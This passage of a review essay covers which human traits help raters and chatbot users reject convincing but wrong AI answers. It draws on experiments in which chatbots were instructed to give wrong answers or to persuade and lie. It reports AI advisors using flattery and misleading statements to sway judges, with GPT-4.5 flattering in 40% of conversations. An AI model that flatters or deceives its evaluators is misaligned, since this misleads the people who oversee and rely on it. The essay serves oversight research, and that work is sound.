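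Knowledge of news sources will not carry over, because a rater who compares answers from one model has no source names to go by. In many headline experiments, false items appear with the name of a dubious website and true ones with the name of a mainstream outlet. Sultan and colleagues found that showing the source raised d′ by 0.44, and some of the apparent benefit of cognitive reflection may have come from using this clue. Hubeny and colleagues showed no sources, and in their studies each standard deviation increase in cognitive reflection was associated with an increase in d′ of 0.15 to 0.22, compared with 0.33 in the pooled data. The comparison is rough because the statistical methods differ, but it suggests that the benefit is smaller without source names but does not disappear.

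Actively open-minded thinking is a good candidate to carry over to model answers, since it concerns how people weigh evidence in general and predicted truth sensitivity about equally well for politics and vaccines. Bullshit receptivity should matter more for fluent, vague answers than for precise, wrong ones. The link with conspiracy mentality was more than three times as strong for vaccines as for politics, which suggests that it depends heavily on the subject, and there is little reason to expect it in judgements of Python programs.

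The findings on age, education and party probably reflect what people know and which falsehoods circulate. Sultan and colleagues note that misinformation in the United States tends to favour conservative positions, which puts Republicans at a disadvantage in these tests. That can't be the whole explanation, because Trump supporters were also somewhat worse at judging the non-political headlines in Pennycook and Rand's first study. But in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 sceptics were, if anything, better judges of AI consultants. The weak result for education concerns years of schooling, so we can infer little from it about whether a chemist can spot a chemical error.

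Acceptance thresholds are even less likely to transfer to model answers. Almost all headline experiments use equal numbers of true and false items, and participants may well expect to be tricked. In Hubeny's political study, participants accepted only 46% of the true headlines. A rater who has just read forty good answers from a model has reason to expect another and would probably set a lower threshold, whatever their personality.

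Partisan fit and familiarity also affect the threshold, but their causes may carry over to model answers. Few answers about code or chemistry favour a party, so partisan fit should matter mainly on contested topics. People also favour claims for reasons other than politics. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), reports that people more readily believe false statements that would make a believer happy. Psychologists think familiar claims seem true because they are easy to process. Raters have rarely seen a model's answer before, but fluent prose is easy to process even on first reading, so it may seem true for the same reason. Sultan and colleagues cite evidence that the familiarity effect is similar at all levels of cognitive ability. If the same holds for fluency, reflective raters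 would be just as susceptible to it as others.

Effort could narrow the differences between people further. If low scorers do badly on headlines because they don't stop to think, paying them to think should help them most. Gawronski and colleagues found that more reflection while reading raised truth sensitivity. The evaluators in Wen's reading experiment already had such an incentive, so a trait that mainly reflects willingness to think would have predicted less about their performance.

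In one experiment that falls between the two kinds of research, people judged news headlines with the help of an AI system that sometimes argued for the wrong verdict. According to the MIT Media Lab, the system's deceptive explanations influenced beliefs less when they were logically invalid, meaning unrelated to the headline. This fits the idea that readers resist errors they can see in the text. People's trust in AI and their own estimate of their prior knowledge affected how susceptible they were, but neither fully offset the effect of a deceptive explanation.

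## Who adopts a chatbot's wrong answer?

Shaw and Nave test some of these predictions directly in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 1,372 people puzzles to solve with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong, and measured several traits to see who adopted its mistakes.

In each of the three experiments, participants typed answers to seven reworded problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). They could consult a chatbot shown beside each problem. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and hidden instructions determined which answer it gave. On some problems, chosen at random, it gave the correct answer. On the rest, it gave the tempting wrong answer with the same confidence and a short explanation.

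The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. The other 238 scored 71.0% on problems where the chatbot was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed someone's answer, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better, but it includes problems on which people never opened the chat. If having a chatbot made no difference on those problems, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points when people consulted it, and its right answers raised accuracy by about 46 points.

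Participants with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of what it told them was wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot was wrong on more problems.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

The second experiment had 485 participants, most of them recruited online. About half had only 30 seconds per problem. The third had 450 online participants. About half of these earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. In both experiments, everyone also solved one problem without the chatbot.

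The table shows how often, on average, people followed the chatbot after consulting it. The last two columns give the truth sensitivity (d′) and acceptance threshold (c) calculated from those average rates. These values are approximate because people chose which problems to ask about.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
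| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Without pay and feedback, people who had read the chatbot's answer were poor at telling whether it was right. Their truth sensitivity was at most about half the average of 1.19 in the news-headline experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled. This comparison is harsh because Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) problems are designed to make the wrong answer attractive.

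Time pressure lowered people's accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% when they solved the problem without a chatbot. It had no reliable effect on how selectively people followed the chatbot (p = 0.10), so the negative d′ in the table may well be due to chance.

Pay and feedback had a larger effect. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of the right ones. Their truth sensitivity therefore improved, but their threshold changed little.

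But pay and feedback also made people better at the puzzles themselves. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2% without the chatbot, and from 30.7% to 45.5% with a wrong chatbot. A wrong chatbot was thus associated with a drop of about 12 points in the unpaid group and 19 points in the paid group. The difference between those drops is uncertain because the score without the chatbot depends on a single problem per person, but these results don't suggest that the harm shrank. People may have rejected more wrong answers largely because they worked out more of the right answers themselves.

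The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of feedback, which showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. Higher stakes alone may not help. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake were not significantly better at rejecting wrong AI advice, and the trend was towards accepting more. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when they had an incentive to be accurate.

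### What the traits predicted

After the puzzles, participants completed questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition, and took the two-minute test of fluid intelligence. Participants in the first experiment also completed a scale of need for cognitive closure (NFCC), a preference for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity.

The next table gives the first experiment's results as odds ratios per standard deviation of each trait. A ratio above 1 means that people who scored higher on the trait showed the behavior more often.

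| Trait | Consulting the chatbot | Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | Adopting its answer after consulting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 0.36 | 3.47 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 1.86 | no clear effect (0.74) |
| Fluid intelligence | no clear effect (0.70) | 1.96 | 0.23 |
| Need for cognitive closure | no clear effect (0.96) | no clear effect (0.84) | 2.11 |

In the last column, the ratios for trust and fluid intelligence apply specifically to wrong answers. For the other two scales, Shaw and Nave refer only to adopting the chatbot's output. The closure result is the weakest of the significant ones (p = 0.036), and Shaw and Nave did not use that scale again.

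Under these ratios, if the average person follows 80% of the wrong answers they read, someone one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence would follow about 48%, and someone one standard deviation higher in trust would follow about 93%.

In the second experiment, trust again predicted both consulting the chatbot and following its advice. Neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence reliably predicted following the advice (p = 0.16 and p = 0.48). But this test combined right and wrong advice. If intelligent people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, the two effects could cancel out, so the result doesn't contradict the first experiment.

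Shaw and Nave don't report separate trait results for the third experiment, but they include it in an analysis of all three. Overall, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Each standard deviation increase in trust multiplied that ratio by 2.81, so more trusting people's accuracy depended much more on whether the chatbot was right. Accuracy depended less on the chatbot in people with higher fluid intelligence, which multiplied the ratio by 0.69 per standard deviation. Need for cognition was a weak moderator in the same direction, multiplying it by 0.83.

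**Trust in AI** has the most consistent results, but it's not clear which way the causation runs, because people who had followed the chatbot and felt confident in their answers may have reported more trust afterwards. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Passing the Buck to AI* by asking participants about AI's accuracy before the task. People who thought chatbots were usually or always correct were more likely to look at the AI's verdict, with an odds ratio of about 1.3.

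High trust in a chatbot also probably makes people more willing to accept its answers, right or wrong, and has less effect on their ability to tell the two apart. Trust should therefore matter less when a rater compares two answers from the same model.

### Not consulting and not believing

A person can avoid adopting a chatbot's wrong answer by never asking for it, or by reading it and rejecting it. Only the ability to reject a wrong answer is useful in a rater, whose job is to read what the model wrote.

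Need for cognition seems to work at least partly in the first way. In the first experiment, people who scored high on it consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong, but once they had consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to adopt its answer. The second experiment supports this more weakly. People who consulted the chatbot at least twice scored slightly lower on need for cognition than those who consulted it once or never (3.36 against 3.57), and the two groups had almost the same fluid intelligence. But Shaw and Nave's test of the difference in need for cognition seems to count each person several times, and their other test of the link between need for cognition and chatbot use was not significant (p = 0.10).

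A rater's enjoyment of effortful thinking could therefore be less useful than the overall accuracy figures suggest. But the first experiment doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. The 95% confidence interval around the odds ratio of 0.74 runs from 0.36 to 1.51. If the average person follows 80% of wrong answers, someone who scores one standard deviation higher on this trait would follow between 59% and 86% of them across that interval.

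Shaw and Nave's analysis of all three experiments suggests that people with higher need for cognition or fluid intelligence are more likely to reject a wrong answer after reading it. The analysis covers only cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. People adopted the wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases, rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 7.1%. The odds ratio for adopting the wrong answer, compared with rejecting it and answering correctly, was 0.46 for need for cognition, 0.37 for fluid intelligence and 4.36 for trust.

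The ratio of 0.46 is within the first experiment's confidence interval, so the two results are compatible, and the earlier one may have had too little data. But the outcomes also differ. The combined comparison leaves out raters who reject a wrong answer without finding the right one, even though they have done their job, so it depends on solving the puzzle as well as doubting the chatbot.

Comparing only people who chose to consult the chatbot can also mislead. Someone who enjoys hard problems may ask for help only when stuck, while someone who dislikes them may ask about everything. The first person would then see the chatbot's answers to harder problems, where its mistakes are harder to spot, and the comparison could hide that person's real ability to resist wrong answers. Experiments in which judges must hear the argument avoid this bias.

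Research on misinformation offers a partial parallel to the first experiment. Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, ran two experiments with 355 and 725 people who read misinformation and then a correction. Fluid intelligence predicted how their attitudes changed in response to the correction, and need for cognition did not. Participants had no chatbot to avoid, so this result fits the idea that need for cognition matters more for seeking information than for judging it. The parallel is only partial because these participants were given a correction and did not have to spot the error themselves.

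### People who could have solved the puzzle anyway

Fluid intelligence has the clearest link with rejecting wrong answers after reading them, but the link may be weak evidence of resistance to persuasion. The intelligence test and the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) both reward reasoning with numbers, and people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Someone who has already worked out that the ball costs 5 cents in the CRT's bat-and-ball problem has an easy reason to reject a chatbot's answer of 10 cents.

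Suppose two groups of people trust their own solution when they have one and adopt the chatbot's answer when they are stuck. The first group can solve 70% of the problems unaided and the second 30%. The first will then reject 70% of the chatbot's wrong answers and the second only 30%, even though both accept every answer to a problem they can't solve. Fluid intelligence would seem to protect people from being fooled. It would even pass the statistical test for a moderator, because the chatbot would affect able people's answers on fewer problems.

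This protection is still valuable to a company when raters can solve the task themselves. It would disappear on tasks they can't solve, where convincing wrong answers are most dangerous. A trait that made people more careful with answers they couldn't check would be more useful there, but these experiments don't isolate one.

Researchers could separate the two by recording each person's own answer before showing the chatbot's, then comparing only people who had started with the same wrong answer or no answer. Shaw and Nave's design doesn't allow this comparison. Participants with a chatbot answered at most one problem without it, too few to estimate how well each person would have done alone.

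### AI literacy and overestimated scores

Does knowing how AI systems work protect people better than general intelligence does? Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked people in the United States to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT. Participants had to send it at least one message about each problem. They then estimated how many problems they had solved correctly.

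The 246 participants in the first study solved 13.0 problems on average but estimated that they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI averaged 9.5. In the second study, participants could earn extra pay for accurate estimates, and one group worked without AI. The 245 ChatGPT users in that study solved 13.3 problems on average and estimated 17.1.

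A 31-item questionnaire measured AI literacy, including how well people thought they understood the technology and how well they could judge its output critically. The correlations below are for everyone who used ChatGPT.

| Self-rated AI literacy | Correlation with score (first, second study) | Correlation with overestimation (first, second study) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | −0.06, −0.04 | 0.21, 0.20 |
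| Critical appraisal | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.10, 0.14 |

ChatGPT got about a third of the problems wrong, so participants had errors to catch. If AI-literate people had been clearly better at catching them, they should have scored higher, but none of the correlations between AI literacy and score was statistically significant. Fernandes and colleagues did not report how often people accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers, so this is only indirect evidence.

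The link between technical understanding and overestimation appeared in both studies, but it's small. People rated their own AI literacy, so the link could also come from a general habit of rating oneself highly, both on knowledge of AI and on a logic test. This makes it weak evidence against AI-literacy courses, which aim to change what people know.

It is also not clear that using ChatGPT caused the overconfidence. In the second study, people without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, and people with it by 3.8.

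These results also bear on an idea the UK AI Security Institute lists, which is to give less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Participants rated their confidence after every problem. In the first study, it averaged 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer are picked at random from the same person, that person was more confident in the correct one about 62% of the time, while chance would be 50%.

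This figure had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points across people. But each person had only about 13 correct and 7 incorrect answers, so chance alone would produce roughly that much spread. Twenty problems are therefore too few to identify which raters' confidence deserves more weight.

People's confidence may be especially unhelpful for spotting a model's mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

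### Decision-making styles and scrutiny

Mei and colleagues studied how people usually make decisions. Buckpassing is a tendency to leave decisions to others, measured by agreement with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." Vigilance means searching thoroughly for information before deciding, and hypervigilance is a rushed and anxious style.

In the study, 810 volunteers from 69 countries judged whether ten statements about nutrition, such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two," were facts or myths. For each statement, they could ask to see an AI verdict prepared with ChatGPT, and then an explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong. The instructions warned that the AI could make mistakes.

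On average, people looked at the AI's verdict for 30% of the statements. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 23% of the time if they had looked and 57% if they had not. When it was right, they were correct 90% and 84% of the time. These comparisons exaggerate the effect of looking at a wrong verdict if people mostly looked when they were unsure. When people looked, they followed 90% of right verdicts and 77% of wrong ones. This gives a truth sensitivity of about 0.5, close to the 0.6 in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, although this task needed knowledge of food instead of arithmetic.

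People who scored high on buckpassing looked at 33% of the AI's verdicts, compared with 25% for low scorers, but this effect fell just short of significance once the researchers controlled for age, education, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI (p = 0.06). High scorers were also more likely to report relying on the AI most or all of the time (20% against 12%).

Decision-making style also slightly predicted scrutiny. People who opened an explanation spent about 14 seconds on it before deciding. A one-standard-deviation increase in buckpassing was associated with about 1.2 seconds less, and the same increase in vigilance with about 1.2 seconds more. Hypervigilance had no clear effect on any of these measures.

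Overall performance did not differ significantly between the styles. High buckpassers did somewhat worse than low buckpassers after seeing a wrong verdict, but that difference was not significant either. As with need for cognition, the clearest differences were in how people used the AI, and there is much weaker evidence that some styles make people easier to fool.

In *Raising the Stakes*, people who took longer to decide rejected more wrong advice, but also more right advice. Slower raters might therefore be less willing to accept any advice, without being better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

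Questionnaires about personality and thinking style may miss differences in how often people accept wrong answers. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that how often a person followed wrong AI advice stayed stable throughout the study but correlated only marginally with need for cognition and the Big Five personality traits. A company that wants raters who rarely accept wrong answers might therefore learn more by having candidates judge a mix of right and wrong answers than by giving them these questionnaires.

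## Which traits have been tested in judges of AI arguments?

Two research teams have measured traits in people who, like evaluators, had to weigh a model's argument before deciding. Recchia and colleagues tested the reasoning skills of people working with a model that was usually right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a questionnaire on how easily they are persuaded. Their model argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it.

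### A model that is right three times out of four

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave each of 192 people in the United Kingdom four hard questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The team chose the questions so that the model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, was right on exactly three of each person's four. (The model is GPT-4 in the paper's introduction but GPT-3.5 in its methods section and appendix.) Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. They put a probability on each answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then revised their probabilities. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

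Participants' average accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better on average by copying its answers.

Participants had some ability to spot errors. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies they accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. Their truth sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 0.6, much the same as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

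Even this figure overstates how often participants resisted a wrong answer. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining several of its replies. The remaining 12 were mostly lucky guesses or slips.

After the main task, participants took four tests without the model's help:

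- a numeracy test on probabilities and percentages
- the CRT-2, a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test with four trick questions that need almost no arithmetic, such as what place a runner is in after passing the runner in second place
- 24 syllogisms, in which people decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises, however odd it sounds
- a puzzle about moving blocks on a grid, adapted from a video game

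Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and the syllogisms (0.15), but not significantly with the CRT-2 (p = 0.37) or the puzzle (p = 0.36). In regression models, which estimate the effects of several factors at once, none of numeracy, the syllogisms or the CRT-2 was a significant predictor.

Those regressions were a poor test of who is harder to fool. The planned regressions of accuracy, which included numeracy and the CRT-2, did not produce a stable estimate, so the team used simpler ones. None of the regressions tested whether a trait mattered more when the AI was wrong, which would make the trait a moderator.

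Accuracy is also misleading in this design, because a person who accepts everything the model says scores 75%, which is above average, despite being fooled by every mistake. The correlation with numeracy could mean that numerate people caught more errors, or that they were more willing to rely on a model they knew was usually right.

### Reading both sides and searching the web

Before their conversations, half the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this overall difference was not significant. On questions the model got wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate (p < 0.001).

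That comparison was not planned in advance, and the result could reflect either greater truth sensitivity or a higher acceptance threshold. Reading both sides made people generally more reluctant to move towards the model's answer. Their odds on that answer rose by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others. Recchia and colleagues found no significant evidence that this reluctance was greater when the model was wrong. The arguments may therefore have raised people's acceptance threshold more than their truth sensitivity, although accuracy did not noticeably fall on the questions that the model got right.

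For their second study, the team hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 similar questions over several weeks. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web before making a final decision. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. The list did not improve the freelancers' accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it.

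After twenty minutes of research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. This also happened in a group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A freelancer who found a web page supporting one claim in the model's reasoning may have taken it as support for the conclusion.

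The study also suggests that seeing a model's answer makes judges more alike in accuracy. A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, with scores from 50% to 90% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Two of them beat all 106 freelancers. The freelancers' standard deviation was only 4 to 6 points, and luck alone would produce about 6 points on 48 questions. If most people largely follow the model, their scores end up near its 75%, and no trait can predict much about their accuracy. Ten people are too few to settle this, and the team did not assign them at random.

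Professional experience in medicine or law did not significantly predict the freelancers' judgements, but few of them had any.

### Advisors that were always, half or never right

Jones and colleagues studied whether people learn to distrust a bad advisor. In each of four experiments, participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. Many answers were counterintuitive. For example, a helium balloon in a car moves forwards when the car accelerates. In the first three experiments, average accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

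Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. On the first four, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The AI advisor was told to be as persuasive as possible and was allowed to lie. Participants knew only that their advisor might not always be correct.

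The experiments differed in several ways:

- In the first, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation.
- In the second, 128 students received no such feedback.
- In the third, the team assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. About half the students saw only a one-line hint from the AI instead of having a conversation.
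- In the fourth, the advisor was either an AI model or another participant, and all the American adults who received advice also received feedback.

The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, AI | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
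| Second, AI | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, AI in conversation | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third, AI in conversation | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Fourth, AI | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Fourth, human | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

With feedback, people trusted an AI advisor much less if it had often been wrong. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Participants switched answers often in the first two experiments partly because they felt unsure about the fifth question, and about 40% would have switched by chance. In the third experiment, people started out 95% confident in a correct answer, but without feedback, an advisor that had never been right still persuaded almost half of them to switch.

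People without feedback did notice some errors. On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, a truth sensitivity of about 0.9. But rejecting a wrong answer did not make them warier of the advisor later. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Evaluators who rate answers without an answer key are in a similar position, so even long experience with a model may not teach them when to doubt it.

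The arguments seem to have helped people spot errors. Students who saw only a one-line hint accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones, so they were no better than chance at telling the two apart.

### Need for cognition and resistance to persuasion

After the conversations in the first three experiments, participants completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale. This questionnaire has three items on each of ten traits, including self-control, willingness to take financial risks, the wish to fit in, and need for cognition. One need-for-cognition item is "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much."

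Jones and colleagues pooled the three experiments and analysed only conversations or hints in which the advisor disagreed with the participant. For each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, the advisor succeeded 3.9 percentage points less often.

The evidence for this effect is moderately strong. The team tested ten parts of a questionnaire, which made a chance finding more likely, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the effect on whether people switched answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The effect on how far their confidence moved towards the advisor's answer remained significant (p = 0.009), at 3.6 points per standard deviation. None of the other nine parts had a significant effect after the correction. A favourable attitude to advertising came closest, and people who scored higher on it gave way slightly more often.

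Shaw and Nave's participants could avoid the advice, but Jones's could not, so the trait seems to affect how people respond to a case once they have encountered it.

However, some of that resistance may have come from arguing back. When the AI advisor defended a wrong answer that the participant had initially disagreed with, it conceded in 11% of conversations, and participants rarely switched to the wrong answer after that. People who enjoy thinking might be better at getting a model to concede, which a rater who only reads a finished answer cannot do.

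### Resisting is not the same as judging well

The trait analysis combines cases in which the advisor was right with cases in which it was wrong. Jones and colleagues adjusted for the average difference between the two, but they don't report the effect of need for cognition separately for each, in either the main results or the appendix. The finding is therefore about resistance to persuasion, which may not mean better discernment.

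The difference could be large. On questions where the advisor's record gave no clue, AI advisors persuaded people 81% of the time when they were right and 71% when they were wrong, which is a truth sensitivity of about 0.3. The table shows two ways a trait could lower the overall rate by about four points if half the arguments are right.

| Person | Accepts right arguments | Accepts wrong arguments | Truth sensitivity (d′) |
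|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 81% | 71% | 0.32 |
| More resistant to everything | 77% | 67% | 0.30 |
| More resistant only to wrong arguments | 81% | 63% | 0.55 |

Only someone who resists wrong arguments in particular would be a better rater than average. The published analysis can't establish whether people with a high need for cognition do this.

The same problem makes the result for expertise hard to interpret. Participants rated how much they had studied physics, logic and probability. Those with more study were more accurate and more confident on the original questions, but they were no more resistant to persuasion overall (p = 0.40). In probability, they were persuaded slightly more often. Yet an expert who has made a mistake should be persuaded by a correct argument, so the pooled analysis could hide a real advantage. The sample also included few real experts, since only 3% of the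 ratings were at the top level.

### Confidence

How confident people were in their first answer was a more consistent predictor. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were surer of their answer changed it less often. For this trait, Jones and colleagues separated right arguments from wrong ones. Among people whose first answer was right, the estimated chance of being talked out of it fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the estimated chance of being corrected fell only from 83% to 77%, which was not a significant change. More confident people were therefore better at telling right arguments from wrong ones.

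One likely reason is that people who are confidently right often know something that contradicts the advisor. But confidence on its own was a poor sign of knowledge. Participants were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The questions were unusually deceptive, so that error rate would probably be lower on ordinary tasks. Also, the trait a company could use to select raters is being a confident person, which is different from being confident in a particular answer.

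Other studies also find that unsure people are easier to persuade, but their results differ on whether this makes them worse judges. When Rahman and colleagues had people discuss COVID-19 claims with a single AI consultant, the least confident judges abandoned 41% of their correct answers, while the most confident abandoned 27%. But the least confident also corrected 54% of their wrong answers, compared with 42% for the most confident. Confidence seems to have made these judges less likely to change their answers, whether right or wrong.

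Unsure judges may even have an advantage when they hear both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The researchers arranged the questions so that about half the judges would start with a mistaken belief. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and those who started with less confidence gained more. With a single consultant, accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after). A company that rejected unsure raters might therefore lose people who make good use of opposing arguments.

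Low confidence in a judgement may also matter more than general attitudes to AI. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), older people were given AI-written arguments against their moral judgements. They were more likely to reverse a judgement if they were less confident in it or found it more difficult, while general trust in AI predicted reversals less well. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, by contrast, trust was the most consistent predictor of following a chatbot. The tasks may explain the difference, since trust in AI could matter much more for a logic puzzle with one correct answer than for a moral question. Because moral questions have no agreed correct answers, the study of older adults measures resistance but can't measure discernment.

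### Flattery

Evaluators' traits only partly explain who gives way, because advisors also differ in how they argue. Jones and colleagues had an AI model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations from their experiments, after checking its labels against those of human coders. They then examined which tactics were associated with success when an AI advisor disagreed with the participant.

Flattery, meaning compliments on the participant's intelligence or reasoning, had the clearest link to participants giving in. The odds of giving in were about 1.6 times as high in conversations with flattery as in those without it, and 1.8 times as high after adjusting for other tactics. Participants were also more likely to give in when the conversation contained misleading statements, though the human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Participants were less likely to give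 in when it contained appeals to authority.

The link with flattery could run the other way, because an advisor might compliment someone who has just accepted its view. To reduce this problem, the team analyzed only the advisor's first message and adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. The advisor's odds of success were still about 2.5 times as high when that message contained flattery. Showing that flattery causes people to give way would require an experiment that adds or removes compliments at random. The team also did not report whether flattery had less effect on people with a high need for cognition.

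Some models flatter judges much more than others. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations, while GPT-5, which replaced it in the fourth experiment, did so in 8%. GPT-5 was still very persuasive. Across that whole experiment, people ended up agreeing with it 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisors.

### Why might need for cognition matter when the CRT-2 did not?

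People do well on the CRT-2 by overruling a tempting first answer, but the initial accuracy of Recchia's participants suggests that most had no strong first answer to a question about surgery or Lojban grammar. It helped them to question the model patiently, such as by asking the same thing in different ways and comparing its replies. The CRT-2's four trick questions may reveal little about that patience. Need for cognition is more closely related to patience, and Jones and colleagues suggest that people who score low on it may be unwilling to work through a fluent, dense counterargument.

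Jones's participants also were not paid extra for correct answers, so willingness to make an effort may have mattered more than it would among raters paid for accuracy.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Recchia's participants could score well by deferring to a model that was right 75% of the time, so a habit of resisting it could make them reject as many right answers as wrong ones. Jones's analysis counted every refusal to switch as resistance, including refusals to accept a correct argument. A trait that made people more stubborn could therefore show a clear effect in Jones's results and none in Recchia's.

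Chance may be enough to explain why the two papers' results differ. Jones and colleagues found an effect equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.08 between need for cognition and whether a person gives way on a single question. Each of Recchia's 192 participants faced only one question on which the model was wrong, and a study of that size would detect such a small correlation only about one time in five. Recchia's CRT-2 result is compatible with any correlation with accuracy from zero up to about 0.2. Neither team gave the same people both tests, so the contrast between the two papers is weak evidence that enjoying thinking protects judges better than a habit of checking first answers.

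## Does expertise protect an evaluator?

A company choosing people to rate medical answers will probably ask about their medical training before it asks how much they enjoy thinking. Expertise can mean several things, and a person can have one without the others. Suppose a model recommends twice the safe dose of a drug. One rater knows the right dose. A second doesn't, but knows where to look it up and how to adjust it for the patient's weight. A third has practised medicine for twenty years without ever prescribing the drug. A fourth just feels well informed about medicines.

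Evaluators can catch a convincing but wrong answer if they know the right answer or can check the one they are given. Credentials and years of practice help only if they bring that knowledge or skill, and feeling like an expert may not help at all. Many experiments record years of practice, which is easy to ask about, but don't show whether knowledge or checking skill explains the result.

### Knowing something the model doesn't

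In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who answered difficult questions with a chatbot's help did better than the chatbot alone or people working alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that skilful questioning had contributed, but when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, they found signs that the participants' own knowledge had mattered more.

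On factual exam questions, longer conversations with the chatbot ended in right answers less often, which suggests that questioning did not expose its errors. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that ended with a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended with a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. These results are consistent with people answering from memory when they know the answer and otherwise accepting what the chatbot tells them. On reading-comprehension questions, where general knowledge is little use, conversation length made no difference.

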